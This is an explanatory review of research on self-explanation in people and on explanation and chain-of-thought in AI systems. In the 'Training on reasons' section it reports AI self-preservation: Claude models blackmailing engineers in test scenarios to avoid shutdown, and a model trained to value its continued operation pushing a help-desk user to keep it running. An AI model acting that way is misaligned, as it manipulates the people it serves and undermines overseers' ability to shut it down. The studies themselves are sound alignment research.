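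Most people expect a simpler method than the university's, such as putting the higher score first. The university's method accounted for all five pairs that participants saw. One of the pairs contradicted the simpler methods for some participants, and four did for others. With four contradictory pairs, participants who explained the rankings improved more than those who wrote down their thoughts, as measured on new pairs where the simpler methods gave the wrong answer. With one contradictory pair, the explainers improved slightly less, but the difference was not significant. Participants who did not explain did not benefit significantly from seeing four contradictory pairs instead of one.

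Explaining an exception therefore seems most useful when a deeper pattern covers it and there is enough evidence to make the learner doubt the old pattern. The music machine result is consistent with this. Colour covered every block, but there were only two exceptions and the children had a strong belief about size. Brockbank and Walker similarly interpret the wider literature as suggesting that explaining can make learners neglect counterevidence, but can help them revise their beliefs when the counterevidence is strong. Learners must also be able to think of the deeper pattern. Williams and colleagues (2013) expect explaining to do little for people who know too little to come up with a plausible one.

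This way of reconciling the results depends on comparing tasks that differ in many other respects. None of these experiments ran the more direct test of giving everyone the same exceptions and varying only whether a deeper rule covered them.

### When ignoring exceptions makes sense

Overgeneralizing is not always a mistake. Williams and colleagues point out that when observations vary a lot, a few exceptions can lead a learner to abandon a real pattern. In the ranking task, for example, someone might attribute a surprising result to a clerical error, and in real life that would sometimes be correct. They also suggest that in mathematics and science lessons, the benefits of generalizing too readily can outweigh the occasional error.

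In the vehicle task, for example, a learner who has memorised ten colours knows nothing about an eleventh vehicle in a new colour. A learner who relies on the climate pattern will usually be right if it continues to hold in eight cases out of ten. Explainers may therefore have learned something more useful than their scores suggest, but the experiment included no new vehicles. The 2011 charity experiment did test people on new personality traits, and explaining had no significant effect.

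The suggestion that explaining feeds stereotypes and conspiracy theories is still conjecture, and Williams and colleagues leave it for future research. The charity experiment comes closest to testing it, since participants linked behaviour to age and personality, but it measured errors about ten invented individuals, not beliefs about real groups. In the 2011 paper, Williams and colleagues add that false patterns may last longer in everyday life, where people seldom find out they were wrong as quickly as they do in an experiment.

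## Explanation and self-explanation in AI systems

AI researchers were using explanations to help machines generalize long before Williams and Lombrozo ran their robot experiments. Williams and Lombrozo's 2010 paper itself refers back to explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program generalizes from a single example by deduction. Suppose the program has rules about what makes something a cup (it must be stable, easy to lift and able to hold liquid) and sees one red cup. It then proceeds as follows:

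1. It proves from its rules that this object is a cup.
2. It checks which features the proof used. The flat base, the handle and the hollow shape were needed, but the colour was not.
3. It drops the colour and keeps the other features as a general rule for recognizing cups.

This is almost literally subsumption, since the program shows that the case follows from general rules. But the program must already have those rules. The people who studied glorps and drents had no such rules and had to guess a pattern from examples, which deduction can't do. Any mistake in the rules also carries over into what the program learns.

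Researchers now use explanations in AI in at least three ways. They train systems to produce explanations, give them explanations as input, or have them reason in words before answering. Training changes the system, while reasoning before an answer normally affects only that answer. A student who explains a text to herself reasons in words and also knows more afterwards.

### Learning by thinking in people and machines

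In her 2024 review, Lombrozo argues that machines can learn by thinking too. One of her examples is OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model that produces text by predicting what comes next. Asked whether 420 is 60 percent of 700, GPT-4 first answered no. It then multiplied 700 by 0.60, got 420 and corrected itself without anyone pointing out the mistake.

It is puzzling that people can learn without receiving new information. Lombrozo's answer is that information can be in the mind without being available for use. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, but still head for it because she has not put the two facts together. Changing the format of information can also make it more usable. For example, converting a number from Roman to Arabic numerals makes it easier to see whether it is even.

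How this works is less obvious for explaining, which often has no explicit premises. Lombrozo suggests that people's preferences among explanations take the place of premises. For instance, people tend to favour explanations with fewer unexplained causes. Someone who chooses between two diagnoses in this way is in effect assuming that such explanations are more probable, even if they have never had that thought, and their conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. Lombrozo expects evolution, experience or deliberate design to have made these preferences somewhat reliable, but she does not think they guarantee the truth.

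Lombrozo discusses chain-of-thought in language models, where a model reasons step by step in text before it answers. According to work she cites by Prystawski and colleagues, this helps partly because training data mostly connects closely related facts. A model that has to link two distant facts directly is likely to get it wrong, but if it writes out the steps in between, it can rely on connections that were common in its training data.

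Lombrozo thinks people and machines are alike in that both do better by producing intermediate steps. She thinks the underlying mechanisms surely differ, and allows that language models may only mimic human reasoning. She also expects the parallel to be weaker for machines that have fewer limits or one narrow job, because thinking things through when the need arises is most useful to a mind that has limited time and memory and can't predict what it will need to know.

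"Learning" also applies more loosely to AI systems than to students. GPT-4's correction did not change the model, which could make the same mistake in its next conversation. Lombrozo notes that systems can improve by training on their own written reasoning, which is closer to what a student does. She leaves open when thinking leads to reliable conclusions, when it misleads, and whether the answer is the same for people and machines.

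### Training agents to predict explanations

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied artificial agents that learn by trial and error in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021). They placed each agent in a simulated room with four objects and rewarded it for picking the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, for example, while the shapes, textures and sizes came in pairs. The agent had to consider all four objects, because among any three, several could look unique in some way.

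During training, the simulation generated short explanations. Some named the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and others stated after each choice why it was right or wrong. The agents learned to predict these explanations while learning the task, and received none when tested.

Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90 percent of the time, in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional version. Agents trained without them did little better than chance in three dimensions. In two dimensions they learned to use position and colour, which were easy to pick up, but mostly failed when the odd object differed in shape or texture.

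In another experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn its rewards by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Those trained on explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as texture, chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time. Lampinen and colleagues also gave agents a "magic wand" that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, so they could test which feature earned the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this.

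Extra information alone does not account for these benefits. Training agents to reconstruct the whole image gave them more information than the explanations did, but did not help as much. Explanations picked at random from other possible rooms did not help at all. Giving agents the explanations as input did not help either, and sometimes reduced the benefit of predicting them. Lampinen and colleagues think an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

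This resembles Bisra's finding that people learn more from explanations they produce than from ones they receive. But the agents learned to reproduce correct explanations that the simulation supplied, whereas the people in the robot experiments had to invent their own and nobody told them whether they were right. The agents also needed many similar explanations, while a person can often use a single one straight away.

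The texture result also offers limited reassurance. Colour, shape and texture predicted reward equally well in training, so the explanations determined which feature the agents used but could not have helped them discover which one was correct. An explanation that named the wrong feature would presumably have steered them just as effectively.

### Training on reasons

Similarly, developers can train a language model on examples of good behaviour alone or on examples that also give reasons for it.

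Anthropic found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In response, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Across three tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then produced new examples whose responses more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

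In a third, even more efficient set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Although the tests put the AI itself in the dilemma, training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples matched the best result from the earlier approach, which used 85 million. The model also behaved better in a broader assessment. Like students who explain, it seems to have improved most on problems unlike the ones it had studied.

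Still, Kutasov and colleagues changed more than whether the responses included reasons. To get the better responses, they gave the model extra instructions, which they removed before training, and these may have improved the responses in other ways too. They use "reasoning" to mean the explanation a user sees. They turned off the separate reasoning the model does before it answers, so the results are not evidence about chain-of-thought.

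de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a simpler comparison. They trained a small language model to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics problems, and then asked it about other subjects, such as what gift to buy. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3 percent of these answers. When every training response also included a sentence stating that it always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5 percent.

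But a sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems, with no mention of boxes, raised it to 62.5 percent, about 60 percent of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences helped less, and only the statement about boxing made the habit nearly universal. Even that statement is a rule and gives no reason for putting answers in boxes. Studies of training on reasons therefore need a comparison with other added text, much as studies of self-explanation need a comparison group that does something equally active.

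De la Fuente and Conmy also trained models on fuller reasons for two more complex behaviours, showing concern for animals and arguing against being shut down. Models showed each behaviour more strongly when the training responses gave reasons specific to it than when they gave mostly ordinary practical reasons. In one test, a model trained to value its own continued operation acted as a university help desk. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that it stay available while the university moved its accounts to a new system. Reasons can evidently help unwanted behaviour spread as well as good behaviour.

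When another model wrote the reasons, the trained model showed the behaviours more strongly than when it rewrote the responses itself, but it also lost more accuracy on a test of science questions.

OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values behind its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave. It plans to share results later.

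### The vehicle task with language models

Lombrozo helped run the closest test of whether explaining in people and chain-of-thought in AI models hurt performance on the same tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave AI models six tasks on which thinking in words makes people perform worse. One was the vehicle task, in which explaining had slowed people down when the climate pattern had exceptions.

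A pattern again fit eight of the ten vehicles, but each was identified by a licence plate instead of a colour. All the model's earlier guesses and the correct answers stayed in its context. Liu and colleagues used 240 lists of vehicles, with the same limit of 15 passes through each. The table gives the average number of passes each model needed.

| Model | Answering directly | With chain-of-thought |
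|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually sorted every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought, it averaged only eight out of ten after 15 passes. Following the pattern for every vehicle would also give eight out of ten, but the average does not show which vehicles the model got wrong.

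This looks much like what happened to people, but the tasks differed in important ways. People explained each vehicle after learning the right answer, so their task tested how explaining affects what people learn from feedback. The models reasoned before each guess, so their version mainly tested how reasoning affects the next answer. People also had to remember the vehicles, whereas the models could look up every earlier answer. Chain-of-thought seems to have drawn the models away from those answers.

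When Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, those using chain-of-thought did as well as those answering directly. So models can reason in words and still perform well on this task, provided they focus on the right feature. However, because the prompt gave away the solution, this result does not show that the models could have found it themselves.

Another result from Liu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the human findings. They replaced the licence plate with a two-valued feature that always indicated the right category, which made the task more like the original robot experiments, where explaining helped people find the rule without exceptions. Chain-of-thought still made the models slower to learn. The models may have favoured an obvious pattern, as people do, but lacked people's tendency to keep looking for a better one.

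Results on the other five tasks were mixed. Chain-of-thought made most models less accurate at judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 64.4 percent. All six models tested on recognizing faces also did worse. But on a task about spotting logical contradictions, where explaining had made people do worse, GPT-4o improved from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of problems. Chain-of-thought made no significant difference when models judged the water level in a tilted glass, and it mostly helped them choose the best apartment from long lists of features.

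Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to limits that people and models do not share. For example, the people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, while language models have read a great deal about it. Models also don't have to hold dozens of facts about apartments in memory. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they adapted the tasks could also be responsible.

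Human failures were still a useful guide to where chain-of-thought might do harm. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with random samples of 50 from an earlier collection of 378. None of 100,000 such samples showed as large an average drop in performance.

### Newer reasoning models

The models tested on the vehicle task date from 2024, and developers have since trained many models to reason at length before answering. There appears to be no published test of these newer models on the vehicle task. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, and it uses hidden rules in games.

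Jin and colleagues gave eight models short records of play in chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were strange. One chess piece moved in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and in blackjack a three-card straight flush won automatically. Most models identified over 90 percent of the ordinary rules. On the strange ones, models trained to reason did worse than those that answered without such reasoning. For one strange chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, compared with less than 25 percent for their reasoning counterparts.

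The comparison has three weaknesses. Three of the four reasoning models were small, while the models they were compared with were large, so size may account for some of the gap. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer was correct. Only some of the strange rules were exceptions to a broader pattern.

Jin and colleagues explain the results in terms of errors that build up during reasoning. In their mathematical model, each step changes the distance between the model's current answer and the truth:

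new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the step changes the answer, and α, between −1 and 1, is how well the step addresses the problem. Ignoring noise, if γ and α are both 0.5, the step removes a quarter of the error. If γ is unchanged but α is −0.5, because the step addresses an irrelevant question, the error grows by a quarter. Every step also adds noise, so beyond some point more reasoning makes the answer worse.

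Unlike the account Williams and Lombrozo propose for people, this one gives broad patterns no special role. The vehicle task could distinguish the two accounts, because random errors should affect all ten vehicles, while an attraction to the pattern should mainly affect the two exceptions.

Some more recent evidence covers how models find rules, but not whether reasoning helps them. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models on text games whose rules they had to discover, and found that their ability to do this was limited and varied between tasks. Models that were better at stating the rules also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task. Among people the correlation was 0.85. Some models may have succeeded just by retrieving examples they had already seen, which is also the strategy that works best in the vehicle task.
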